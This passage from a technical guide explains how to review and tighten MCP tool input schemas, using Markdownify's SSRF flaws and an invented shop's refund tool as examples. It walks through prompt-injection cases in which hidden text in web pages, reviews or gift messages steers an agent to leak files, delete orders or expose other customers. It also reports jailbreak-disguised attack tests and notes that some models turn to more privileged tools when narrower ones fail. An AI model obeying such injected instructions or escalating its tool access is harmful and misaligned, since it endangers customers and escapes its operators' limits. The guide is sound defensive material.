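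Every call in this chain fits its tool's schema. The `url` field first brings in the hostile instruction and later carries the stolen data out.

The developer's first fix added two checks. The address had to begin with `http:` or `https:`, and the host could not be a private IP address, one of the numeric addresses that work only inside a network. *markdownify mcp Report* later showed that private pages and internal services were still reachable. The second check examined only the text of the host name, without looking up the IP address behind it. It rejected `127.0.0.1`, for example, but accepted `localhost`, which normally leads to the same machine. The server also followed redirects without checking them, so a public page that passed the checks could forward it to a private one.

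In December 2025 Snyk published a second advisory with the same title, for CVE-2025-65512. It describes the new flaw as a bypass of the first and lists no fixed version. The records differ on which versions are affected. GCVE (2025) limits the bypass to version 0.0.2 and earlier. For the original flaw, its updated record lists versions before 1.0.0, while NVD's *CVE-2025-5276 Detail* (2025) refers to all versions. An organisation that uses Markdownify should test its copy instead of relying on a version number.

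Even a perfect check for private addresses would not stop the server from sending the stolen data to the attacker's website in steps 3 and 4, because that website has an ordinary public address. A reviewer has to check separately which addresses the server can read from and what the model can write into those addresses.

Other servers have had the same flaw. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) reported that the `web_url_read` tool in `mcp-searxng` also checked the host name without looking up the address it pointed to. In August, *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a tool that checked only whether its `url` value was a well-formed web address, a check that an internal address can pass.

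### Identifiers that the login should fix

Some fields ask the model for a fact that the system already knows:

```json
"customer_id": { "type": "integer" }
{ "customer_id": 40718 }
```

Suppose a shop's order tool takes a customer number and returns that customer's orders. Customer 40178 asks about an order, but the model swaps two digits and enters 40718. If the shop numbers its customers consecutively, 40718 is probably a real customer, and the agent shows one customer another's purchases. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a product review that tells the model to look up a particular customer. The schema would accept both calls because it allows any whole number.

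He and colleagues describe a case in `mcp-server-git`. When starting the server, an administrator could restrict it to one repository, the folder that holds a project and its history. But every call also contained a `repo_path` field, and before version 2025.12.17 the server did not properly check that field against the restriction. A model calling the server could therefore override the administrator's choice and work on a different repository.

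A reviewer can find such fields by asking whether the correct value would change if somebody else were logged in. If so, the value should probably come from the login or the configuration. Besides customer numbers, this often applies to the sender's address on an email, the name of a company account, or the role under which a query runs. But a support worker's agent needs to choose among customers, so its server has to check that the worker is allowed to access each one.

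### Enumerations that mix reading with deleting

The values in an enumeration may differ greatly in what they do:

```json
"action": { "enum": ["view", "update", "delete"] }
{ "action": "delete", "order_number": "20418853" }
```

A reviewer who searches only for free text would miss this field. Suppose it belongs to a tool named `manage_order`, and the host lets users approve a tool once and then runs later calls without asking. An employee who approves the tool to view an order has also approved deletion. Later, somebody asks the agent to "clear" an old order from the screen, and the model chooses `delete` instead of leaving the record alone. A customer could also put an instruction in an order's gift message, which the model would read while viewing the order.

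MCP's safety annotations describe a whole tool, so they do not solve this. The correct label for `manage_order` is destructive, but a host that relied on it would ask for confirmation every time somebody viewed an order, and people who see constant requests may stop reading them. Afsar found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations at all, and that each server had annotated either all of its tools or none.

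Fields with other names can have the same problem. A tool that forwards web requests may have a `method` field in which GET reads a record and DELETE removes it. A true-or-false field named `permanent` can turn a reversible deletion into an irreversible one. The reviewer should check each value and note which ones the organisation would want a person to approve.

### Open objects and undeclared fields

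A developer who does not want to list every setting may add one field that holds them all:

```json
"options": { "type": "object" }
{ "options": { "refund_to": "new_card" } }
```

The schema requires an object but places no limits on what it contains. If the code passes the object to a payment program, the model can use any setting that program offers. The developer may have had only a currency and a receipt language in mind, while the program also lets the caller choose where to send the money. The possible actions are then listed in the program's documentation rather than in the schema, and the next update can add more.

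A tool can accept unexpected fields even without an `options` object. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) examined the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers, mostly from the Smithery registry, and found that every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level. A reviewer should expect this gap almost everywhere, and the important question is how each server handles the extra fields.

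Many servers ignore undeclared fields. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared field to five web services, one rejected the call and four returned normal results. Ignoring the field can mislead the model. Suppose the model adds `"preview": true` to a cancellation because other tools have such a setting. The server ignores the field and cancels the order, although the call was meant as a trial run.

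Other servers use fields that they never declared. The published schema of Markdownify's `webpage-to-markdown` lists only `url`, but the code that Shi and colleagues reproduce also reads `projectRoot` and `uvPath` from the call. GCVE's *GHSA-45QJ-4XQ3-3C45* (2025), the record of another flaw in the same server, shows that `uvPath` is the first part of a command that the server runs. Its value therefore decides which program starts. If a call omits `uvPath`, the server uses a default, so routine tests would show nothing unusual.

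A model is unlikely to guess the name `uvPath`, because the definition does not contain it, but an attacker can find the name in the public code and put it in an injected instruction. The value then reaches the server only if the host passes on undeclared fields. The recorded attack instead used a declared field for the path of a presentation file, which the server placed in the same command. According to the record, version 0.0.2 fixed that flaw.

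The reviewer should compare the field names in the schema with those the code reads. Nested objects need a separate check, because a schema can forbid undeclared fields at the top level and still accept them inside a nested object such as `options`.

### Numbers and lists without bounds

The type `number` accepts negative values, zero, and amounts far beyond anything the tool should handle:

```json
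"amount": { "type": "number" }
{ "amount": 2000 }
```

A customer might be due a refund of 20 euros. The model enters 2000 because many payment systems count in cents, but this tool counts in euros, so the shop refunds a hundred times too much. The amount has the right type and the call names the right order, so the schema accepts it as it would a correct call. Specifying euros in the description would help against honest mistakes but not deliberate misuse. Negative values are also worth checking, since some code might treat a negative refund as a charge.

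A field that accepts a list of any length can turn a small action into a large one. If a tool has an `order_numbers` field like this, a single call can cancel a thousand orders, and a user who approves it may see only the beginning of the list. Checking the format of each order number would not help, because every number might be genuine. A tool that cancels one order per call gives a person or a monitoring program a chance to notice the problem after the first few.

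For read-only tools, the number to limit is usually the size of the result. A `limit` field without a maximum lets the model request an entire customer table when it needs only five rows. The whole table then enters the conversation, and a later tool call could send it elsewhere.

### Optional fields with powerful defaults

When a call leaves out an optional field, the server has to do something, and the schema may not show what. Suppose the shop has a tool that emails payment reminders, with one optional field for the group of customers who should receive them:

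```json
"customer_group": { "type": "string" }
{ }
```

A call with no arguments is valid, so if the code treats a missing group as "all customers", the shop emails everyone. The model might omit the group because the user did not mention one, or because it predicts that the server will request one. An injected instruction can also be less conspicuous, since it only has to get the model to omit the field.

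An invalid value may have the same effect as no value. Li and colleagues searched for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the range in the required format, "51,200", they got 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead of the comma, they got 160,884, the same number as with no range, because the service had discarded the filter without reporting an error. In a search, this gives a wrong answer, but if the reminder tool treated an unknown group the same way, a spelling mistake would send the email to every customer.

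In the same experiments, an agent dropped the department field on its own after two failed searches for engineers and received a count of more than 42 million people. It then tried another department. If the tool had sent messages or deleted records, the unfiltered call would already have done the damage.

Reviewers also cannot assume that models will leave optional fields empty. When Li and colleagues showed models the full schema of a service with twenty fields, two models filled in a field on every call even though they could not have known its value, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it was shown. The average call included 5.4 fields for a task that required three. A risky optional field can therefore cause trouble whether the model leaves it empty or fills it in, and the outcome may change when the organisation switches models.

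For each optional field, the reviewer should find the line of code that handles a missing value. Settings such as `dry_run`, `overwrite` and `notify` need particular attention because their defaults determine whether an action takes place. The reviewer should also check how the code handles empty strings and empty lists, because it may treat them as missing.

### Fields that can carry private data out

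The last kind of loose field may work exactly as its author intended:

```json
"delivery_notes": { "type": "string" }
{ "delivery_notes": "Leave with neighbour. Customer is in hospital until Friday." }
```

The customer told the shop's agent about the hospital to explain a change of date. The courier needs to know where to leave the parcel but not why. The model included the reason because it seemed helpful, and the information is now in another company's records. An injected instruction could also make the model copy the whole conversation into the notes. The ContextLeak experiments showed that a hostile publisher can obtain private context through a tool's description. A text field that accepts too much can also leak that context, even when the tool's publisher is honest.

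Fields named `notes`, `context`, `reason` or `message` are the obvious places to look, but any text that leaves the organisation can carry stolen data, including a search phrase, a file name or the title of a calendar invitation. In the Markdownify demonstration, the stolen file was sent inside a web address. The reviewer should therefore judge such a field by who receives its text. A note that stays in the shop's own order system is a much smaller risk than the same note in a courier's system, even if both fields have identical schemas.

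Even a short field can leak sensitive data. A limit of 100 characters keeps out most of a conversation but leaves room for a password or card number, and an agent that can call the tool repeatedly can send a longer text in pieces.

### Tracing each field through the code

A schema with thirty fields may contain several of these problems at once, and some fields have more than one. The reviewer can work through them in this order:

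1. List every field that the running server declares, including those inside nested objects. For each one, record its type, its limits and whether it is required.
2. Search the code for fields that it reads from the call but the schema does not declare.
3. Follow each value to the last function that uses it. A file path in Markdownify, for example, passes through two functions before it becomes part of a command, and the first of them looks harmless.
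4. Write down the worst value that the schema and the code both accept, and what would happen. Do this without considering how likely the model is to choose it.
5. Note whose text could influence the value. A field that the model fills from web pages or customers' messages is more exposed than one that it fills from a list in the organisation's own database.

The reviewer can then rank the fields by the harm that the worst value would do. If time is short, commands and file paths are the best place to start, since they account for 36 of the 53 vulnerabilities in Shi and colleagues' survey. However, those figures come from security reports, which would not normally include mistakes such as a refund in the wrong unit or an email to every customer. The reviewer has to ask the people who run the business which mistakes of this kind would do the most harm.

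## Tightening a schema field by field

A reviewer who has found the loose fields should remove as many as possible before limiting the rest. Writing a careful pattern for a customer number is wasted effort if the model should never supply that number. The invented example below shows six changes to one tool, in that order.

The shop's support agent talks to customers who have logged in. It has to do two things, change the customer's delivery address and refund an item from the customer's own order, but the shop has given it this tool:

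```json
{
  "name": "update_account",
  "description": "Updates a customer's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "action": { "type": "string" },
      "value": { "type": "string" },
      "options": { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "action"]
  }
}
```

The shop's backend recognises twelve values of `action`. Besides the two that the agent needs, they include changing the email address, adding store credit and closing the account. The `value` field holds whatever the action requires, and `options` passes any further settings to the backend. The schema accepts all three of these calls:

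```json
{ "customer_id": "40178", "action": "set_address", "value": "Lindenweg 4, 50667 Köln" }
{ "customer_id": "40178", "action": "refund", "value": "2000", "options": { "order": "20418853" } }
{ "customer_id": "40718", "action": "set_email", "value": "thief@example.com" }
```

Customer 40178 asked for the address change. The refund should have been 20 euros. The email change gives a stranger control of another customer's account, because the shop sends password resets to the new email address.

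### Six changes to the tool

The `action` field comes first because it determines what a call does. The shop replaces the tool with two, `change_delivery_address` and `refund_item`, and drops the other ten actions. With separate tools, the host can ask for confirmation before a refund without asking before every change of address. A refund pays out money, whereas staff can correct an address until the parcel leaves the warehouse. An enumeration with two values would also exclude the other ten actions, but it would keep refunds and address changes in one tool.

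Next, the shop removes `customer_id`, and the server identifies the customer from the login instead. It has to do this on every call, because in Model Context Protocol, credentials belong to each request, not to the connection. If the server identified the customer once and reused that identity for later calls on the same connection, it could apply one customer's identity to another's request.

The third change replaces free text with identifiers and enumerations. A refund needs an order number, the item's line in that order and a reason from a short list. MCP's design advice is to prefer opaque identifiers, because people and programs can guess identifiers with a visible structure. The shop's eight-digit order numbers are easy to guess, so the server must check that the order belongs to the caller. An address cannot be an enumeration, because a customer who has moved needs to enter one the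 shop has never seen. But it can be split into four fields, and the country can be an enumeration of Germany and Austria, the two countries the shop delivers to.

The fourth change removes the amount field. The server looks up what the customer paid for the item, subtracts any earlier refund and returns the remainder to the original card. The model can no longer confuse euros with cents, and an injected instruction cannot increase the refund or send it to a different card.

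The shop then limits the remaining fields by setting a length for each piece of text, a number of digits for the order and the postcode, and a range for the line number. Finally, it makes both objects reject undeclared fields. It has also removed the `options` object, because neither operation needs it.

```json
[
  {
    "name": "change_delivery_address",
    "description": "Changes the current customer's delivery address for orders that have not left the warehouse and for all future orders.",
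    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "street": { "type": "string", "minLength": 3, "maxLength": 80 },
        "postcode": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,5}$" },
        "city": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 60 },
        "country": { "enum": ["DE", "AT"] }
      },
      "required": ["street", "postcode", "city", "country"],
      "additionalProperties": false
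    }
  },
  {
    "name": "refund_item",
    "description": "Refunds one item from the current customer's own order to the original card and returns the amount. Nobody can reverse the refund.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "order_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
        "item": {
          "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50,
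          "description": "The item's line number in get_order_status"
        },
        "reason": { "enum": ["not_delivered", "damaged", "wrong_item"] }
      },
      "required": ["order_number", "item", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
]
```

The street and city fields still accept up to 140 characters of free text combined, so the server must never make either one part of a command or query.

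### Counting what the changes removed

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers. The original tool could apply any of its twelve actions to any customer, which makes 2.4 million possible customer-action pairs.

| Version of the tool | Customers | Actions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200,000 | 12 | 2,400,000 |
| Split into two tools | 200,000 | 2 | 400,000 |
| Customer taken from the login | 1 | 2 | 2 |
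| All six changes | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This count doesn't measure risk. Computing the refund on the server prevents a 2,000-euro mistake, and closing the object keeps out unlisted settings, but neither changes the number of pairs. Deleting 100,000 dormant accounts would halve the original figure but barely change what could go wrong. The count gives a newsletter subscription the same weight as closing an account, and it doesn't reflect how likely a model is to make each call.

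The count of two also depends on code that the schema does not show. If the server fails to check who owns an order, `refund_item` can refund anyone's purchases, and the count returns to about 200,000. The count is still useful for comparing versions of one tool. If an update raises it from two to several thousand, the reviewer should ask why.

### Keywords that do less than they seem to

Some JSON Schema keywords enforce less than their names suggest. The rules below come from the two documents that define the 2020-12 version. The core specification (JSON Schema, 2022) covers how keywords work in general, and *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines most of the individual limits.

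| Part of a schema | Something it accepts | Reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"type": "string", "pattern": "[0-9]{8}"` | `"--output=20418853.txt"` | A pattern can match any part of the text | `"^[0-9]{8}$"` |
| `"type": "string", "format": "email"` | `"no address here"` | Validators leave format checks off by default | Turn the check on, or check in code |
| `"type": "boolean", "default": true` | A call without the field | `default` only documents a value | Require the field |
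| `"type": "integer"` | `-3` | Numbers have no built-in limits | Add `minimum` and `maximum` |
| `"minimum": 1` with no type | `"all"` | The limit applies only to numbers | Add `"type": "integer"` |
| `"type": "string", "maxlength": 80` | Text of any length | Validators should treat an unknown keyword as a comment | `maxLength`, with a capital L |

The symbols `^` and `$` tie a pattern to the beginning and end of the text, and both have to apply to the whole pattern. `^small|large$` accepts anything that begins with "small" or ends with "large", while `^(small|large)$` accepts only the two words. Programming languages treat these symbols slightly differently. In Python, for example, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so an order number followed by a line break can pass.

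Turning on `format` helps less than one might expect. Wright and colleagues allow a validator to check some formats and skip others, and they recommend that the application itself check what a value means. Even a full check would cover only the value's form, so it would accept the internal address in the Markdownify example.

The `default` keyword can cause a more serious misunderstanding. Suppose a deletion tool has an optional `dry_run` field with `"default": true`. Based on this schema, the model may omit the field to request a trial run. But ordinary validation does not add the missing value, and the server's code may treat a missing `dry_run` as false. Some validators can fill in defaults, but the reviewer has to confirm that the server uses that option.

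A typo such as `maxlength` for `maxLength` leaves the field without a limit, but it is hard to notice because the schema is still valid and correct calls still pass. Sending one value that the schema should reject will reveal the mistake.

### Closing an object that has several parts

The keyword `additionalProperties` causes trouble when a schema borrows fields from another one. Suppose the shop keeps a shared definition of an address and wants to add a field for delivery notes:

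```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "allOf": [{ "$ref": "#/$defs/address" }],
  "properties": {
    "delivery_notes": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 100 }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Here `$ref` brings in the shared definition (not shown), and `allOf` requires the call to satisfy it. This schema rejects every call, although a developer would expect it to accept an address with notes and nothing else. Under the core specification, `additionalProperties` applies to any field not declared beside it in the same schema object, so it rejects `street` and `postcode`, but the shared definition requires them.

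The developer will notice this at once, but may fix it badly in a hurry. Deleting `additionalProperties` makes the calls work but lets the object accept any field. Moving it into the shared definition also fails, because that definition then rejects `delivery_notes`. JSON Schema's *Extending Closed Schemas* demonstrates this failure with an American address.

The proper fix is to replace `additionalProperties` with `"unevaluatedProperties": false`, which also allows fields that the borrowed definition has successfully checked. A validator written for an older version of JSON Schema may not support `unevaluatedProperties`, in which case it will probably ignore it and leave the object open. The shop's two tools declare all their fields in one place, so the simpler `additionalProperties` is enough for them.

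### What MCP has allowed since July 2026

JSON Schema 2020-12 became MCP's default in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but tool authors still could not use all of it. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) explains that the protocol's formal definition allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level of an input schema. A single field could have a pattern or an enumeration, but a rule connecting two fields had to go into the description or the server's code. The proposal became part of the July 2026 specification and lifted this restriction.

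Authors can now write conditions. German postcodes have five digits and Austrian ones have four, and the shop's pattern accepts either length for either country. Adding these lines to `change_delivery_address` fixes that:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "country":  { "const": "DE" } } },
"then": { "properties": { "postcode": { "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" } } },
"else": { "properties": { "postcode": { "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" } } }
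```

A schema can also use `oneOf`, which requires a call to match exactly one of several alternatives. McBride and Hungerford give the example of a search tool that takes either an `id` or a non-empty `name`. A call with valid values for both matches both alternatives, so it fails. But `{"id": "abc", "name": ""}` passes, because the empty name fails the second alternative and the first does not check `name`. Adding `"unevaluatedProperties": false` would reject it. Anyone who uses `oneOf` should test such half-valid combinations.

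Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates both features with an invented banking tool named `transfer_funds`. The tool handles internal and wire transfers, which need different fields, and transfers over 10,000 dollars also need an approval code. One version states the approval rule only in its descriptions, and the other puts it in the schema. Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code, and neither recorded the transfer. The version with descriptions returned "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The version with the full schema named the missing field, so the agent took the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on its second attempt.

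The demonstration shows that an agent can repair a call when it knows what is wrong. It is weaker evidence about schemas than about error messages, since an ordinary check in the server's code could have named the missing field just as clearly. Caldeira also removed the code from the first call on purpose, because a capable model often includes it without help. Still, the model can read a condition in the schema before making the call, which is an advantage over putting the same condition in the server's code.

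### What the larger vocabulary costs

A complicated schema takes longer to check. Nested alternatives add work, and some patterns become extremely slow on certain inputs. For example, when many validators check a long row of digits followed by a letter against `^([0-9]+)+$`, they try a huge number of ways to divide up the digits. A hostile publisher could use either to tie up a host that validates its schemas. Model Context Protocol therefore advises limiting a schema's depth, the number of schemas inside it and the time each check may take.

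A `$ref` can point to a web address as well as to another part of the same schema. If a host fetched these addresses automatically, a publisher could use a tool definition to make the host open pages inside the organisation's network. MCP forbids automatic fetching. It also advises that a schema should fail if it cannot work without the missing part, since ignoring the reference would remove the limits defined there. The owner of a remote schema can also change it after a reviewer has approved the tool, even though the tool definition stays the same. The simplest policy is to accept only references that begin with `#`, which stay within the schema.

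Support for the new keywords also varies, as Ola Hungerford shows in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*. Hungerford gave 24 models six tools that relied on different parts of the 2020-12 vocabulary, with 20 attempts for each combination. The main problems were these:

- Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older one refused any schema with `oneOf` at the top level, before the model had seen it.
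- Moonshot's own interface refused a schema for a list with fixed positions. Its Kimi K3 model handled the same schema on every attempt when another company, Together, ran it.
- Two Qwen models wrote invalid arguments for the top-level `oneOf` on every service that accepted the schema.
- Two Gemini 3.1 models handled plain enumerations perfectly. When a schema gave each option both a value and a display title, they returned the title.

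Conditions with `if` and `then` did not fail in the main comparison, although one model-provider combination in a side experiment got them right only 25% of the time. Most of the prompts contained values that already fitted the schema, which could have made the test too easy. Hungerford repeated the test on 22 of the models with more natural requests, and 115 of 128 results did not change. The 13 that changed came mostly from weaker models. Gemma 4 31B, for example, fell from 65% to 0% on the top-level `oneOf`.

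These results support splitting `update_account` into two tools. The shop could now combine the address change and the refund in one tool as alternatives under `oneOf`, but an agent that uses Claude through Anthropic's interface could not load that tool. The results also support using plain enumerations with readable values, such as `not_delivered`, rather than codes with separate titles.

McBride and Hungerford warn that a host written for the earlier rules may fail on any keyword beyond the original three. Read literally, that includes `additionalProperties`, so an organisation with old hosts should test even a simple closed schema on them. A published limit also may not be enforced. Hungerford found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python version of MCP's official software checked 2020-12 schemas faithfully until the developer chose a suitable validator.

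### When a schema is too tight

Any limit can block a legitimate request. A pattern that allowed only the letters A to Z in a city's name would reject Köln. The shop's maximum of 50 lines would prevent a refund for line 55 of a large order. Computing the amount on the server rules out partial refunds, so the agent cannot offer one to a customer who would keep a scratched table at a discount. The shop could find some of these cases in advance by running a year of past addresses and refunds through the new schemas and reading every rejection.

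When a tool refuses a call, the least harmful outcome is that the agent tells the customer it cannot help and says who can. The agent may also look for another way to complete the task. Yang and colleagues found that some models turn to tools with more privilege after narrower ones fail, so an overly restrictive tool can make an agent more dangerous if the agent also has access to a powerful one.

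The model may also choose a permitted value that is close to the right one but wrong. Suppose a customer has moved to Basel, in Switzerland, where the shop does not deliver. The model writes `CH` as the country and gets an error that lists `DE` and `AT`. Under MCP, hosts should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the call. The model then tries again with `AT`. Swiss and Austrian postcodes both have four digits, so the new call passes every check, and the customer's next parcel is addressed to a place that does not exist.

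Software that constrains the model's output, such as Anthropic's strict mode, can make this mistake harder to see. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *better models worse tools* (2026), it can enforce the values of an enumeration, so the model cannot write `CH` in the country field. If the model calls the tool at all, it has to choose Germany or Austria, and the log shows one valid call with no earlier error.

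How often a model picks a listed value when none fits the request will vary with the model and the wording, and an organisation can measure this by testing such requests. The description can state what to do in that case. For the country field, it could say that the shop delivers only to Germany and Austria and that the agent should tell other customers so. The error message should repeat this, because a message that only lists the permitted values may lead the model to pick one.

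For the `reason` field, an "other" option is better. A customer whose card the shop charged twice has a good claim to a refund, but none of the three reasons is true. Without another option, the model might choose `wrong_item`, and the shop would pay on the basis of a false record. The field could become:

```json
"reason": {
  "enum": ["not_delivered", "damaged", "wrong_item", "other"],
  "description": "Use other if none of the first three is true. It pays nothing and sends the request to staff, who reply within two days."
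}
```

The server must not pay anything when the reason is `other`. Otherwise, the model or an attacker could choose `other` to avoid the rules for the listed reasons. The tool should also return a message saying that staff will decide, or the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

This design suits requests that are legitimate, too varied to list, and able to wait for a person. It is a poor choice for the country field, because staff cannot deliver to Switzerland either. It also fails if nobody reads the queue. If many requests arrive as `other`, the staff should look for a common reason and add it to the list. If the model often chooses `other` when a listed reason applies, the names or the description probably need revising.

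Sometimes the agent lacks a fact that the customer could supply. MCP lets a server respond to a call with a question for the user. The host displays the question, then repeats the call with the user's answer. If an order contains two identical lamps and the customer has reported one as broken, the server can have the host ask which one, so the model does not have to guess.

### What no schema can express

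A call can satisfy every limit in the shop's new schema and still be wrong:

```json
{ "order_number": "20418853", "item": 1, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The JSON would be identical if the order belonged to another customer, if the shop had already refunded the item, or if the lamp had arrived intact. It would also be identical if the customer had asked only how refunds work, or if the model had found the instruction in a gift message. A validator therefore has to return the same result in every case.

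This limit is deliberate. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, forbids validation keywords from accepting or rejecting a value based on anything except the schema and the value itself. It allows separate checks that consult outside data but leaves them out of the standard. The draft is not yet ready to replace the 2020-12 version, whose limits also compare a value only with the schema.

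Ownership is the clearest example, since only the shop's records show whose order it is. The server would have to check the owner even if the schema enumerated the customer's own orders, which MCP allows by letting a server return different tools to callers with different permissions. The list would go out of date with the next purchase, and a host that reused one customer's definitions for another would reveal the first customer's order numbers.

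Approval has the same problem. In Caldeira's banking example, the schema requires a fixed approval code for large transfers and also contains that code. Any model that reads the definition can copy it, so a correct code doesn't show that anyone approved the transfer. Caldeira calls the code a placeholder for the demonstration and advises verifying approval on the server in real systems.

Schema validation also checks only one call at a time. `refund_item` limits each call to a single item, but an agent could call it fifty times in a minute, and every call would be valid. Enforcing a limit on the number or total value of refunds requires a record of earlier calls.

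Intent is harder to check than ownership. The server has no record of it, and even the host has only the conversation text, so someone would have to infer what the customer wanted. Before it pays, the server can send the customer a question that names the item and the amount, as it does for the two lamps. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a similar example where a server asks for confirmation before deleting three files. The server should write the question from its own data, because a summary written by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

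## Deciding where each limit is enforced

A limit in a tool definition is enforced only if a program checks it. A description that mentions only "the current customer's own order" does not block a refund on somebody else's, and `"maximum": 50` does not block a larger value if no code reads it. For each limit, the reviewer has to find out which program checks it and whether that program has the information it needs.

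A limit can act in five places. A call meets them in this order:

1. the words of the description, which influence what the model writes
2. the software that generates the model's output, which can restrict the output to the schema
3. the host, before it sends the call
4. the tool server, before it acts on the arguments
5. the authorisation rules or sandbox that limit what the server's code can do

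The shop's refund tool provides a test for all five. Customer 40178 has logged in and wants a refund for a broken lamp in order 20418853. The model swaps the last two digits and writes this call:

```json
{ "order_number": "20418835", "item": 1, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The call satisfies the schema, but order 20418835 belongs to another customer. An injected instruction could produce the same call.

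### Words in the description

Shi and colleagues tested how much protection text alone can give. Their system, SpellSmith, reads a tool's definition and estimates which fields could carry an attack. It then adds a warning to the description, naming the sensitive operation, the exposed fields, the likely types of vulnerability and the requests the model should refuse. After the model writes a call, SpellSmith also makes it recheck the user's request, the tool and the arguments before the call is sent.

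The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts, based on real vulnerabilities, for 130 tools on 45 servers. They disguised the requests with ten known jailbreak strategies, which are ways of persuading a model to do something it would normally refuse. The model was GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Text added to the description | Without a second look | With a second look |
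|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning about this class of vulnerability | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's own warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

These percentages fit three attempts at each prompt. If so, the lowest figure represents one success in 2,376 attempts.

The second look alone helped more than the best warning alone. The most puzzling result is that the wrong warnings worked almost as well as the right ones and much better than the general warning. Perhaps any specific warning, even one that names the wrong danger, makes the model more suspicious of a tool. A more suspicious model may also refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every call would have scored 0%, and Shi and colleagues report no tests with harmless requests.

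The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might need the warnings less or respond to them differently. Every attack came from the user's prompt and no server was malicious, so the experiment does not cover instructions hidden in a web page or descriptions that a publisher writes to mislead. Shi and colleagues also describe SpellSmith as about as effective as repairing the code, but their experiments compare different warnings with each other, not with repaired servers.

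A correct repair works with every model and every wording of an attack, whereas a warning depends on how the model responds each time. Warnings make most sense while an organisation waits for a repair, or when it cannot change the server. The wait can be long, since the unrepaired vulnerabilities in the survey had been public for an average of 92 days. If a call could do serious harm, it is safer to remove the tool until the repair arrives.

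Written instructions do not reliably stop the test call, because the model sees only eight digits and has no record of who placed the order. The description already limits refunds to the customer's own orders, and SpellSmith's second look includes checking whether the user appears authorised, but neither supplies that record. The model might notice the swapped digits if the customer typed the correct number earlier, but if the customer typed the wrong number, it has nothing to compare it with.

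### Restricting generation to the schema

A language model writes its output in tokens, one at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. *Constrained decoding* changes how the software picks:

1. Before the model starts writing, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text that fits the schema.
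2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It masks out every other token by setting its probability to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and repeats the process until the JSON is complete.

Take the customer who has moved to Switzerland, and suppose the model is about to fill in the `country` field, which accepts only `DE` and `AT`. With invented probabilities, and each country code counted as a single token, the step looks like this:

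| Next token | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `CH` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `AT` | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| `DE` | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 0 |

Austria's new probability is 0.06 divided by 0.09, the sum of the two permitted probabilities, or about 0.67. The model assigned 90% probability to a value that the schema forbids, and the software turned this into a valid call that probably names Austria. Constrained decoding reliably prevents wrong types, missing fields and undeclared fields, but it doesn't prevent a valid call with the wrong value.

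In the test call, the pattern for `order_number` requires eight digits. Both 53 and 35 fit the pattern as the last two digits, so the mask allows either.

### What the providers' strict modes require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a mode that constrains tool calls. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode produced valid JSON that might not match the developer's schema (OpenAI, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). The current modes differ in their defaults and in how they treat unsupported keywords.

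OpenAI recommends always turning on strict mode. In this mode, every object must set `additionalProperties` to false and mark every declared field as required. A developer who wants an optional field has to let it take the value `null`, so the server's code must handle `null` as carefully as a missing value. If `strict` is true and the schema breaks either requirement, OpenAI rejects the request.

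If the developer leaves out `strict`, the result depends on which OpenAI interface they use. The Responses interface tries to convert the schema to the strict form. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort calls and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response, which a developer could easily overlook. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default.

Anthropic's strict mode is off unless the developer turns it on for a particular tool. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, it supports enumerations, simple patterns and required fields, but refuses these limits with an error:

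- minimum and maximum values for numbers
- minimum and maximum lengths for text
- limits on the length of a list, except a minimum of 0 or 1
- objects that accept undeclared fields
- references to schemas at an outside address

The shop's two tools use six unsupported limits: the minimum and maximum lengths of the street and city, and the minimum and maximum values of the item's line number. Strict mode would reject both tools as written. The shop could replace the line number's range with an enumeration of the numbers 1 to 50, as Anthropic does for passenger numbers in one of its examples. A pattern can limit a string's length, but Anthropic does not support complex patterns with large ranges. The simplest solution is to give the model a reduced schema and have the server check the model's arguments against the full one.

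Anthropic's software libraries can automatically remove an unsupported limit such as `minimum: 100` from a schema and write it into the field's description, which turns an enforced constraint into an advisory one. Only some of the libraries' helpers then check the model's output against the original schema. In TypeScript, for example, `zodOutputFormat()` checks Claude's structured answers but `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()` does not. An MCP host that moves limits into descriptions needs its own check unless the server is known to perform one.

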